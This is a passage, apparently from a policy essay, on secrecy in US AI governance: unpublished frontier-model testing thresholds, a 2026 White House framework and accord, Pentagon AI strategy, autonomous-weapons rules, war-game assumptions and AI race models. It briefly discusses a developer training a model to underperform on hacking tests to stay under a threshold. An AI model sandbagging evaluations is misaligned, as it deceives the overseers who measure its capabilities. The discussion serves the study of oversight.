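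No step in the order matches the 12 days between the preview and the go-ahead. Section 3 provides for government access *before* trusted partners get a model. With GPT-5.6, the partners already had it, and the company was waiting to release it to the public. In practice, the government had added a second checkpoint that was not in any published rule.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that is very critical of Trump, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system and flatly contradict the order's promise not to create one. The first claim is stronger than the second, because the promise covers only what "this section" authorises, and another clause preserves departments' existing powers, including Commerce's power over exports. Commerce could therefore use those powers to take a model off the market without technically breaking the order's promise. But a company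 that gets a "voluntary" request two weeks after seeing this happen to a competitor has good reason to agree. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, and outsiders can't tell how much it was influenced by what happened to Anthropic.

The restriction on Anthropic may have been justified. The Congressional Research Service says the company's model showed advanced cyber capabilities, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done something similar. A few weeks' delay can give software companies time to fix flaws before criminals use a new model to find them. But the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. It had designated the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

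To decide between these explanations, outsiders would need to know how Mythos and Fable scored, what score the government considered too high, and whether GPT-5.6 scored higher or lower. If Anthropic's models were much better at hacking than OpenAI's, that would support the harsher treatment. If the models were about equal, favouritism would be more plausible, though weaker safeguards at Anthropic might also explain the harsher treatment.

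### The unpublished framework

In early August a White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework was complete, in time for the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order doesn't classify the framework, and the official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details. Nvidia staff took part in meetings about the framework, but uninvited companies did not know what was in it, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

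The fullest account of the framework's contents comes from several anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop*. They said that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The developer of a closed-source model runs it on its own computers or a partner's and does not let others download it.

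This definition doesn't fit well with the order, which promised a threshold based on measured cyber capability. "State-of-the-art" is a comparison with other models, so a model could qualify in August and no longer qualify by December without changing. Whether a model is closed doesn't affect how well it can attack a power company. Perhaps the classified threshold is more precise than the framework. If so, a company that has read only the framework still can't predict whether its model will be covered.

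The most consequential detail in the leak is the exclusion of open models, which anyone can download. Axios's sources said that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release. There is some sense in that, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, but this is also a reason to test an open model before release, when the developer can still hold it back. The administration may have wanted to help American open models compete with Chinese ones, or it may have listened to companies that favour open models. Nvidia's chief executive, a prominent supporter of open models, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before the meetings on the framework. The timing is not proof that he influenced it, and outsiders cannot investigate further without the drafts and the companies' comments.

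Other leaked terms are more reassuring. The government would store the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs of who did. These measures would address some of the Congressional Research Service's concern about theft. If officials published an outline of them, security experts could look for weaknesses. This would create little risk as long as the outline left out the location and design of the systems.

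Various administration officials would take part in the review, rather than a single office. It is unclear how this fits with the NSA director's role under the order, or who would make the final decision if the reviewers disagreed. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. With a nearly finished model, testers can measure what users will receive, whereas an early version may improve a good deal after the test. But a company that learns of a serious problem a month before launch has already spent most of the money and will be reluctant to retrain the model.

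The sources could not say which "trusted partners" would get models early, or whether they might include foreign governments. The European Union declined to comment when Axios asked, and Britain didn't reply. The Center for American Progress warns that officials might give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that anybody has planned this, but publishing the list of partners, or even just the rules for choosing them, would make it much harder to do.

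By mid-September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). By then, advocacy groups had also asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### The accord and order of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), developers of the most advanced models should have four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into systems without permission. An internal team checks that this monitoring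 works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure managers fix the problems.

The external auditor could provide a useful challenge because she would see evidence hidden from the public and most officials. But she would report to the company's own board, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, according to Axios' *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Neither outlet's account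 suggests that the signatories agreed to publish the government's framework or its threshold.

Trump also signed an executive order that day, which changed testing even less. The White House fact sheet presents it as a change of name, under which federal agencies are to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The main practical effect for outside critics is that they now have to search government records for both terms.

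### A threshold that outsiders could check

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on rules that the public can't see. Suppose the government gives each model 50 hacking tasks and calls it covered if it solves at least 30, or 60%. A model with a true success rate of 55%, meaning the share it would solve of an endless supply of similar tasks, should fall below that threshold. It would solve 27.5 of 50 tasks on average, but more on some sets than on others.

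If the tasks are independent of each other, the chance that it solves at least 30 is the sum, from *k* = 30 to *k* = 50, of

C(50, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(50 − *k*),

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 50. The sum comes to 28.6%. More than a quarter of the time, then, the government would call this model covered because of luck. The opposite mistake happens too. A model with a true rate of 65%, which ought to be covered, falls short of 30 tasks 18.6% of the time.

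Retesting changes these figures greatly, and whether they rise or fall depends on the rule. The table assumes each retest uses 50 new tasks.

| Rule | Chance that the 55% model is covered | Chance that the 65% model escapes |
|---|---|---|
| One test of 50 tasks | 29% | 19% |
| Two tests, and crossing the line in either is enough | 49% | 3% |
| Two tests, and the model must cross the line in both | 8% | 34% |
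| One test of 200 tasks, with the line at 120 | 9% | 6% |

A government might choose the second rule if it mainly fears missing a dangerous model, or the third if it mainly fears delaying harmless products. Both choices are defensible, but they reflect different policies, and the NSA has no special expertise in choosing between them. Economists, software companies and hospital administrators all know something about the harm each mistake would do. The longer test makes both mistakes rarer but requires writing four times as many tasks.

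Officials could publish the following facts without revealing any of the tasks.

- **The number of tasks.** With this figure, a statistician can tell how much luck affects a result. She would also want to know how many of the tasks resemble each other, because ten versions of the same puzzle tell a tester little more than one.
- **The threshold, and the date of the last change to it.** Companies and critics could then see whether officials had moved the line just before or after a particular model arrived.
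- **The number of attempts.** A model that solves a task 15% of the time on a single try has an 80% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. A score means little unless readers know which figure the testers counted.
- **The retest rule.** This should cover who may ask for another test, whether the tasks are new and which result counts. Otherwise officials could let a favoured company try again and refuse the same chance to a rival.
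- **The error rates.** The government could estimate how often models just above and just below the line end up on the wrong side of it.

A company that knows the threshold may adjust its model to score just below it, either by training the model to do badly on hacking tasks during a test or by submitting a weaker version. This is the best objection to publishing the threshold. But the order already allows officials to share assessments with developers, who have the strongest reason to cheat, so keeping the threshold from everyone else does little to stop them. Testers can do more by changing the tasks often and checking whether the model the company sells performs like the one it submitted.

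Scores for named models could still help a thief choose a target, so officials might publish the general rule immediately and the scores several months later, when newer models will probably have surpassed the old ones.

These facts would let outsiders check whether the government applied its rule consistently, but not whether the exercises measured the right danger. A model might solve 40 exercises that no real attacker would bother with, or fail 30 because the testers gave it poor tools. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people shouldn't accept high-stakes judgements in this field purely on faith in institutions. Someone outside the testing agencies would have to see at least some of the exercises to check whether they resembled real attacks.

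## Defence planning for AI

Once a government has tested a model, its armed forces have to decide what to do with it. A defence ministry usually turns an idea about AI into a plan in five steps, although the steps overlap and officials often go back to an earlier one.

| Step | What officials work out | What the public normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Threat estimate | What a rival's military AI can do now and may do later | A short version without the evidence |
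| Strategy | What the country wants from military AI, and which risks it accepts | A summary, or a main text without its annexes |
| War games | How the strategy might fare against a rival who fights back | Occasional findings, seldom the rules |
| Budget | How much to spend, and on what | Most of it, except secret programs |
| Operational plan | Which units would do what in a particular war | Nothing |

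The budget is the most open step because Congress has to vote on it. According to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*, the Trump administration asked for $55 billion in fiscal 2027 for the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons, which had $225 million the year before. Outsiders can tell from the 240-fold increase that the department is betting heavily on drones, but they can't tell which threat estimate persuaded it or what the drones would do in a war. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, told a hearing that policy probably lagged behind the funding.

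Leaks fill some of the gaps. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone work under one four-star headquarters. The detailed timetable became public two months later, when a reporter obtained a one-page memo that *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes. The project's leaders planned to consult Congress about new powers by 31 December, choose a commander by 7 January and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. They added that if Congress passed no law, Hegseth could delegate "available authorities" instead. Vincent notes that a new command of this type must be authorised by statute. A lawyer could question the fallback without knowing anything secret about drones, but only if she knew about the plan.

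### The strategies of 2018 and 2026

The Defense Department wrote a classified AI strategy in 2018 and published an unclassified summary in February 2019. In the summary, the department named China and Russia as countries investing in military AI, gave a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center the job of spreading the technology internally, and promised American leadership in military ethics and AI safety. Readers could argue with those aims, but they couldn't tell how much of the classified reasoning the summary included.

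The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, published the orders in Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 but kept an annex secret. The public memorandum refers to the annex once, as a document "provided by separate cover" that contains special initiatives. The same sentence mentions "classified annexes", so there is probably more than one. The department's AI office has to rank the secret initiatives alongside the public ones by speed and impact, and senior officials get a progress report every month.

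The 2026 text contains more that outsiders can follow up. Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects", including one on new ways of fighting with AI and one on AI agents that would help manage battles, and gave each six months to show something to its first users. He told the AI office to get new commercial models to the troops within 30 days of their public release. He also created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and ordered an end to "blockers" in a list of areas that includes testing and certification. This could mean obstacles to testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he meant that testing itself was an obstacle.

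The core of the strategy is Hegseth's judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system reliably does what its users intend. There is a decent case for hurrying, since commercial models improve within months and the Pentagon has a long history of buying software that was out of date by the time it arrived. But Hegseth published no estimate of either risk. He wrote that the United States leads its adversaries without naming any of them or saying how large the lead is, and he did not estimate how often a hurried system would fail. The annex may contain both figures, or it may be that nobody worked them out.

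Congress has set a much slower timetable for checking the models. The 2026 defence authorisation act requires the department to finish a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). At Hegseth's pace, the troops could have used several generations of models by then. The law also leaves out systems with fewer than 500 users a year, which Basumallik and colleagues point out could include some of the most powerful ones.

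### Directive 3000.09

The department has been more open about Directive 3000.09, its main rule on autonomous weapons, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It cleared the revised text for public release. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, went through the revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

Designers must build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without someone controlling every shot. Officials must also test the hardware and software, and the controls must be "readily understandable" to trained operators, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains.

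The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to review some new autonomous weapons twice. The policy chief, the research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. The policy chief, the acquisition chief and the vice chairman must then approve it before it is fielded. The weapon must go back for review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment later change beyond what was originally approved. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

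The public knows far less about how officials apply the rule. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had so far had to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) saw two possible explanations: either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or some had met them and received waivers. Outsiders couldn't tell which was true. Congress has since demanded annual reports on approvals and deployments, and in the 2026 act it added a requirement for written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice goes to the defence committees and has to be unclassified, apart from an optional annex, but nobody has to publish it. The department doesn't have to tell the committees if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

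In NSPM-11, the White House gave Hegseth until 3 September 2026 to update the directive on autonomous weapons and told him to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued for widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that picks targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. Senator Gallego (2026) was more worried about what the department might remove. A week after the memorandum, he asked Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or weakened human judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths or injuries.

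In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* still described the update as work to come. By early December, no revised text appeared to be public. The department may have been late, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it. If it did issue one, the defence committees should know, because the 2024 authorisation act requires the department to brief them within 30 days of any change. Everyone else would still be reading and criticising the 2023 rule, unaware that it had been replaced.

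Congress may write some of the rule into law, which would make that part public and stop the department from changing it alone. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 5 June, the day Trump signed NSPM-11. That version would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying which human commander authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The Senate's version is much more detailed, although Basumallik and colleagues note that it doesn't directly address waivers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described its final passage as uncertain.

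Lawmakers are also looking at AI that helps write military plans. Conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise, who check each other's work. An analyst interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* said that an AI system may consider the same factors, but that it is almost impossible to understand how it reached a decision. If he is right, plans made with AI could receive less internal criticism before any outsider has a chance to see them.

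### The committee on future AI

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the Defense Department to set up a committee by 1 April 2026 on AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence. The committee must forecast where the technology is heading, assess how adversaries may use it, write a policy for adopting and governing it, and propose safeguards, including ways for humans to override a system.

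The deputy secretary must report the findings to the defence committees by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified, though he may add a classified annex, and he must publish the unclassified part. This duty to publish is firmer than almost any in NSPM-11. But if he puts the whole assessment of adversaries in the annex, the public will see the policy without one of the main reasons for it.

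The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs chair the committee, and the other named members are senior officers and officials of the same department. Hegseth may add people from "innovation centers", which could bring in companies or universities, but he doesn't have to. So the committee is mostly a way for the department to think ahead, and it may be more useful for publishing a report that outside critics can use than as a critic itself.

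Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed, but this is weak evidence because nobody had to announce it. They were more concerned that Congress had given it no staff or budget of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before its report was due. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a briefing on the department's plans for the committee, which may have helped keep attention on it.

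### Offices that are supposed to ask awkward questions

The Pentagon has long employed people to question its plans. The best known worked in the Office of Net Assessment, a small team founded in 1973 that compared American strengths and weaknesses with those of rivals, often over decades. It reported to the defence secretary and had no weapons program to protect. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, closed the office, reassigned its staff and asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with the department's priorities.

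The department said it was closing the office to concentrate resources on the most pressing threats. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the closure short-sighted and said it would leave the country less prepared for future wars. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, had complained for years about the office's spending on outside contracts. His complaint is a good reason to audit the contracts, but a weaker one for closing an office whose job was to look past the most pressing threats. The plan to rebuild the office around the secretary's priorities has a similar problem, because its staff would find it hard to tell him those priorities are wrong.

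Two months later Hegseth roughly halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing, leaving it with 46 people. Congress created the office in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions and report the results to the secretary and Congress. Hegseth called many of its functions redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. He had a point about duplication, since the military services run their own tests, but the services also want their weapons to pass. Reed warned that such a small office might not be able to oversee the most important programs properly.

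The office that the Pentagon picked in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI is also understaffed. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials told the auditors that AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

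It has also become harder to find out who is in charge. After Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence", the department renamed its AI office and redesigned the website, which by late November listed only two officials. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that spokespersons would not confirm who ran Maven, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that reorganising is normal but that the name of Maven's manager "isn't a minor detail". It would presumably matter to an engineer who finds a flaw in the system and needs to know whom to tell.

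### A war game with a hidden assumption

War games are good at revealing problems nobody had thought of, because players who want to win will look for weaknesses in the other side's plan. They are much weaker evidence that a plan will work, because the designers decide beforehand how well each weapon performs, how capable the rival is and what counts as winning.

In Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, a retired Marine general named Paul Van Riper led the enemy side and sank much of the US fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships, carried on, and restricted what he could do next. They had a practical excuse, since many troops were waiting to practise the later stages. But anyone who heard only that the American side had won would have drawn the wrong lesson. The public learned about the restart because Van Riper's complaints reached the press.

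Designers can mislead people without interfering. Suppose a country called Blue has an AI system to direct the drones that defend a strait. Its engineers want six more months of testing. A rival called Red is working on an equal system, and Blue's intelligence analysts supply the lag, the number of months until Red can field it. The designers score each option in points of expected damage to Blue.

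If Blue fields the system immediately, there is a 20% chance of a serious failure, such as drones attacking Blue's own ships. Blue would lose 50 points in a failure, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10 points. If Blue tests first, the engineers fix the fault, but Blue loses 5 points for every month that only Red has a working system.

| Red's lag | Cost of fielding now | Cost of testing first | Advice |
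|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 | 3 × 5 = 15 | Field now |
| 12 months | 10 | 0, because Blue is still first | Test first |

Even if nothing else in the game changes, the advice changes at a lag of four months, when testing leaves Blue behind for two months and also loses it 10 points. Officers could play the three-month version a hundred times and get a very reliable picture of what happens if Red is three months behind, but this wouldn't help them find out whether Red is that far behind.

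Treating the lag as fixed also leaves out the analysts' uncertainty. If they think three months and twelve months are equally likely, testing has an expected loss of 7.5 points and is better than fielding the system immediately. Blue should field immediately only if the analysts put the chance of the short lag above two-thirds. If an intelligence report calls the short lag "likely", that might mean 60%, in which case Blue should test, or 80%, in which case it should field immediately.

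Suppose the department announces that Blue did best when it fielded the system without delay. That result depends on the estimate of Red, but most readers will take it as a finding about testing. An outside engineer might also believe that the risk of failure is 35%, which would raise the expected loss from fielding to 17.5 points and make testing the better choice even with the short lag. To make that argument, she would need to know that the designers had used 20%.

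There are legitimate reasons to keep such numbers secret, since the estimate of the lag may come from a spy and Red could use the failure rate to work out where to attack. But if they are secret, outsiders can learn from a published result only roughly what the designers already believed. Hegseth's judgement that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment has the same form as the first row of the table, but without the numbers.

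His strategy may also make it harder to design war games that could prove him wrong. Exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems face a funding review, presumably to stop officers from rehearsing old habits. But the simplest way to find out whether AI helps is to play the same battle with and without it, and an officer who wants to run the version without AI now has to justify its funding.

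### Britain and China

Britain publishes its general policy and many of its rules. It issued a defence AI strategy and a policy called *Ambitious, safe, responsible* in 2022, then a rulebook, JSP 936, in November 2024. An article comparing national standards, published on the Australian Army website The Cove, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from JSP 936 and "meaningful human control" from the policy. These phrases are about as loose as the American one, and British critics can argue over them in the same way. The 2025 defence review, which outsiders led, promised a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027, a deadline to which critics can hold the government. Threat estimates and operational plans stay secret, as they do in Washington.

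China publishes much less. Its 2017 national plan for AI is public, and in a 2019 white paper the government described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms. In 2021 it submitted a paper to the United Nations that urged states to be cautious about military AI. But it gives only broad figures for defence spending and appears to have no public counterpart to Directive 3000.09. Foreign researchers piece together some of the rest from sources such as procurement notices.

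This makes the lag assumed in any real war game against China especially hard for outsiders to check, because the estimate has to rest largely on secret intelligence. Outsiders can test Chinese commercial models against American ones, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. But an army can be a year behind in models and ahead in getting them to its troops, or the reverse, and outsiders can't tell which from the public scores.

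## What secrecy protects and how it lets mistakes survive

Estimates of a rival's military AI usually rely on informants, intercepted messages or satellite pictures, and the rival would try to cut these off if it learned of them. Suppose a published American strategy mentioned that a Chinese laboratory finished training a certain model on 3 May. If only thirty people there knew the date, the laboratory's security staff would have thirty suspects. The informant could be killed, and the United States could lose her future reports. Officials who wrongly withhold a paper can correct the mistake by releasing it later, but they can't undo a release. This is a good reason to lean towards secrecy when material could expose a source, even though under the classification order, officials in serious doubt should lean towards openness.

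A plan can lose its value when a rival reads it. If the rival knows which kind of cyberattack Washington would treat as an act of war, it can stay just below that line. If it knows which chip supplier Washington considers irreplaceable, it knows what to sabotage. Publishing a plan's weaknesses lets friendly critics suggest fixes, but hostile readers may exploit those weaknesses before anyone fixes them.

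Some material used to test AI models is dangerous even in the hands of individuals or small groups. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon includes the correct answers, and a record of the prompts that got past a model's safeguards is close to a set of instructions for bypassing them. An honest critic who keeps a copy on a poorly secured laptop also creates a risk.

Officials may also write more honestly for a small audience. A diplomat who thinks an ally's AI regulator is incompetent won't say so in a paper that the ally will read. There is a little evidence for this. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports that Canadian government analysts gave numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports and left them out of the finished ones, though the reason may have been house style rather than caution. Candour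 is also a better reason for keeping drafts and advice secret than for keeping secret the assumptions a government finally adopts, which somebody ought to have to defend.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Governments have another reason for secrecy if openness would lead them to take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which openness often has this effect on teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

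A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given how it expects the others to choose.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the runner-up can overtake a leader that takes too many precautions by taking fewer itself. To stay ahead, the leader must limit its safety level, *s*, to Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability and *e* is the enmity between teams, unless its lead is large enough for full safety. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses *s* = 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If teams know only their own capabilities, a strong team expects to be well ahead and takes more care. Most of the danger then comes from weak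 winners, and a weak team can win only if all the others are even weaker.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams. A higher μ means that capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Enmity *e* | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
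| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk is lowest when nobody knows any side's capability, including their own. Classification can't achieve this because it can hide a government's capability only from its rivals, not from the government itself. Keeping rivals from learning about each other cuts the risk from 42% to 33% with full enmity and μ = 2, but raises it from 42% to 56% with half the enmity and μ = 1. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can interfere with the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

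In this model the highest score wins every time. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. In their version, which has two states, the chance that state 1 wins is

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If *m* is 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time. If *m* is 50, it wins 99% of the time, which is nearly the case that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

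Whether secrecy makes a race safer depends partly on how much luck decides the winner. Rivals who can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are almost level and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger unless small leads decide the race. In the example they plot, secrecy is safer only when *m*, which measures how much small leads matter, is above about 6.

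Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s, attributing the hurried American programme to ignorance of how few missiles the Soviet Union had. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about his factories. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had only 4 intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had learned the truth. The example therefore supports the claim that secrecy can start a race more strongly than the claim that openness would stop one.

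Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter most when a new technology is a further version of an existing one. Much of today's AI fits that description, which would favour secrecy, although a new method could still let a trailing state win. A government that wants to know whether its secrecy makes the race safer therefore has to estimate *m*. AI researchers outside government could help if they knew officials were relying on such an estimate.

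Both models concern what rivals know about each other's capabilities. They give no reason to think that publishing a safety rule or an assumption about export controls would make anyone race faster.

### Inspections that expose too much

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals would often both gain by agreeing to stop and letting each other check. They seldom do, and the usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A state can prove that it isn't cheating by opening its factories and bases to inspectors, so Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why a state might refuse.

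Their explanation is that an inspector who can see whether a base holds forbidden weapons can also see how to attack it. Inspections under an agreement must therefore be thorough enough that a cheat would probably get caught, but limited enough that the inspecting side isn't tempted to use what it learns for an attack or an arms build-up of its own. If any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would reveal too much, no agreement will hold, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

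Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured Washington, whose intelligence agencies still believed in 2002 that the programmes existed. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships, which their spies could count without inspections, but failed to limit armies and air forces.

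AI looks more like cyber weapons than warships. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit because they are small and resemble civilian products, and the same is true of AI models. An inspector checking that a data centre wasn't training a forbidden model might have to examine its chips, its software and perhaps the model itself, all of which would interest a thief or a saboteur.

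This gives a government a serious reason to keep a rival's inspectors out and to be careful about what it tells its own citizens, since the rival will read anything it publishes. But the harm comes from the particular secrets that could be exposed along with the fact someone wants to check. A government can sometimes keep those secrets separate, for example by testing a model on a computer that holds nothing else of value. Secrecy is also part of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because each side arms when it can't see enough to trust the other.

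### How a secret mistake lasts

Secrecy reduces the number of people who might notice a mistake. If each reader of a plan independently has a 5% chance of spotting a certain flaw, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten readers will spot it, and a more than 99% chance with a hundred. The law professor Ashley Deeks argues in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* that involving fewer people can make a policy worse from the start and help officials hide missteps afterwards. Her example, in an extract published as the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, is the reported North Vietnamese attack on two American destroyers that the Johnson administration used to justify escalation in 1964. She thinks Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such open-ended authority to use force if more legislators and officials had known the truth. Nobody can test that, but they could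 at least have debated the evidence.

The readers of a secret plan are also less independent than this calculation assumes, since its authors often help choose them. Even an author who isn't trying to avoid criticism will naturally invite colleagues she trusts when she has a deadline, and they have probably read the same reports and worked on the same problem for years. If all ten believe that export controls work, the chance that one of them will question this may be little better than with a single reader.

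Insiders may also stop listening to people without clearances. In late 1968 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on Vietnam for the Pentagon and the RAND Corporation, warned Henry Kissinger, who was about to enter government, that this could happen to him. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir. Ellsberg told Kissinger that the new secrets would first thrill him, then make him feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without them. After about two weeks he would think everyone else was the fool. He would need two or three years to learn that secret information is often wrong too. Until then, he would listen to an outside expert while wondering, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said this was so tiring that people gave it up and stopped listening, as he had himself.

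This is one man's recollection, published decades later. *Who Will Tell the People?*, a largely admiring review of the memoir in The Nation, cautions that his understanding of his relations with others is open to question. But the habit he described is understandable, because the official's question is often fair. An outsider who proposes talks with a rival may not know that the rival has already refused them in private. The official's mistake is to discount everything she says equally. No intercepted message could refute her claim that fifty test questions are too few to tell two models apart, for example.

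Even an official who wants to learn from past mistakes may have no record of them. Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence organisations seldom score their forecasts. Analysts usually avoid numbers, few organisations routinely track outcomes, and some people may be nervous about the results. Secrecy makes mistakes even harder to learn from. If officials revised a classified annex's estimate of how far a rival lagged behind, no newspaper would compare the old and new figures. The people who wrote the original figure might have changed jobs by then without explaining to their successors how they got it wrong.

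### Overclassification

All of this gets worse if the government keeps more secrets than it needs to. Former officials' estimates of the share of classified material that needs a lower marking, or none at all, range from half to nine-tenths. These are guesses, and many are old. Each official was judging from the documents she happened to see, which were not a random sample, and the officials may have meant different things by "overclassified". There appears to be no recent estimate based on independent review of a random sample of documents. It would be unwise to apply any of these figures to AI strategy, where overclassification could be more or less common than average.

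Individual cases are firmer evidence that the problem exists, but they don't show how common it is. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified papers, spent years requesting documents about the first American nuclear war plan. When it received some of them in 1996, reviewers had removed references to the "Sino-Soviet Bloc" as the target, although it was common knowledge where the United States had aimed its missiles during the Cold War. The Archive appealed, and the Pentagon took eight years to restore the words. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was withholding some of the plan's general objectives, which it had published in another document four years earlier. Redacting facts that anyone can already read protects very little. The Archive publicises the worst examples, but this one shows that reviewers in the same department can reach opposite decisions about the same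 sentence.

### The double black box

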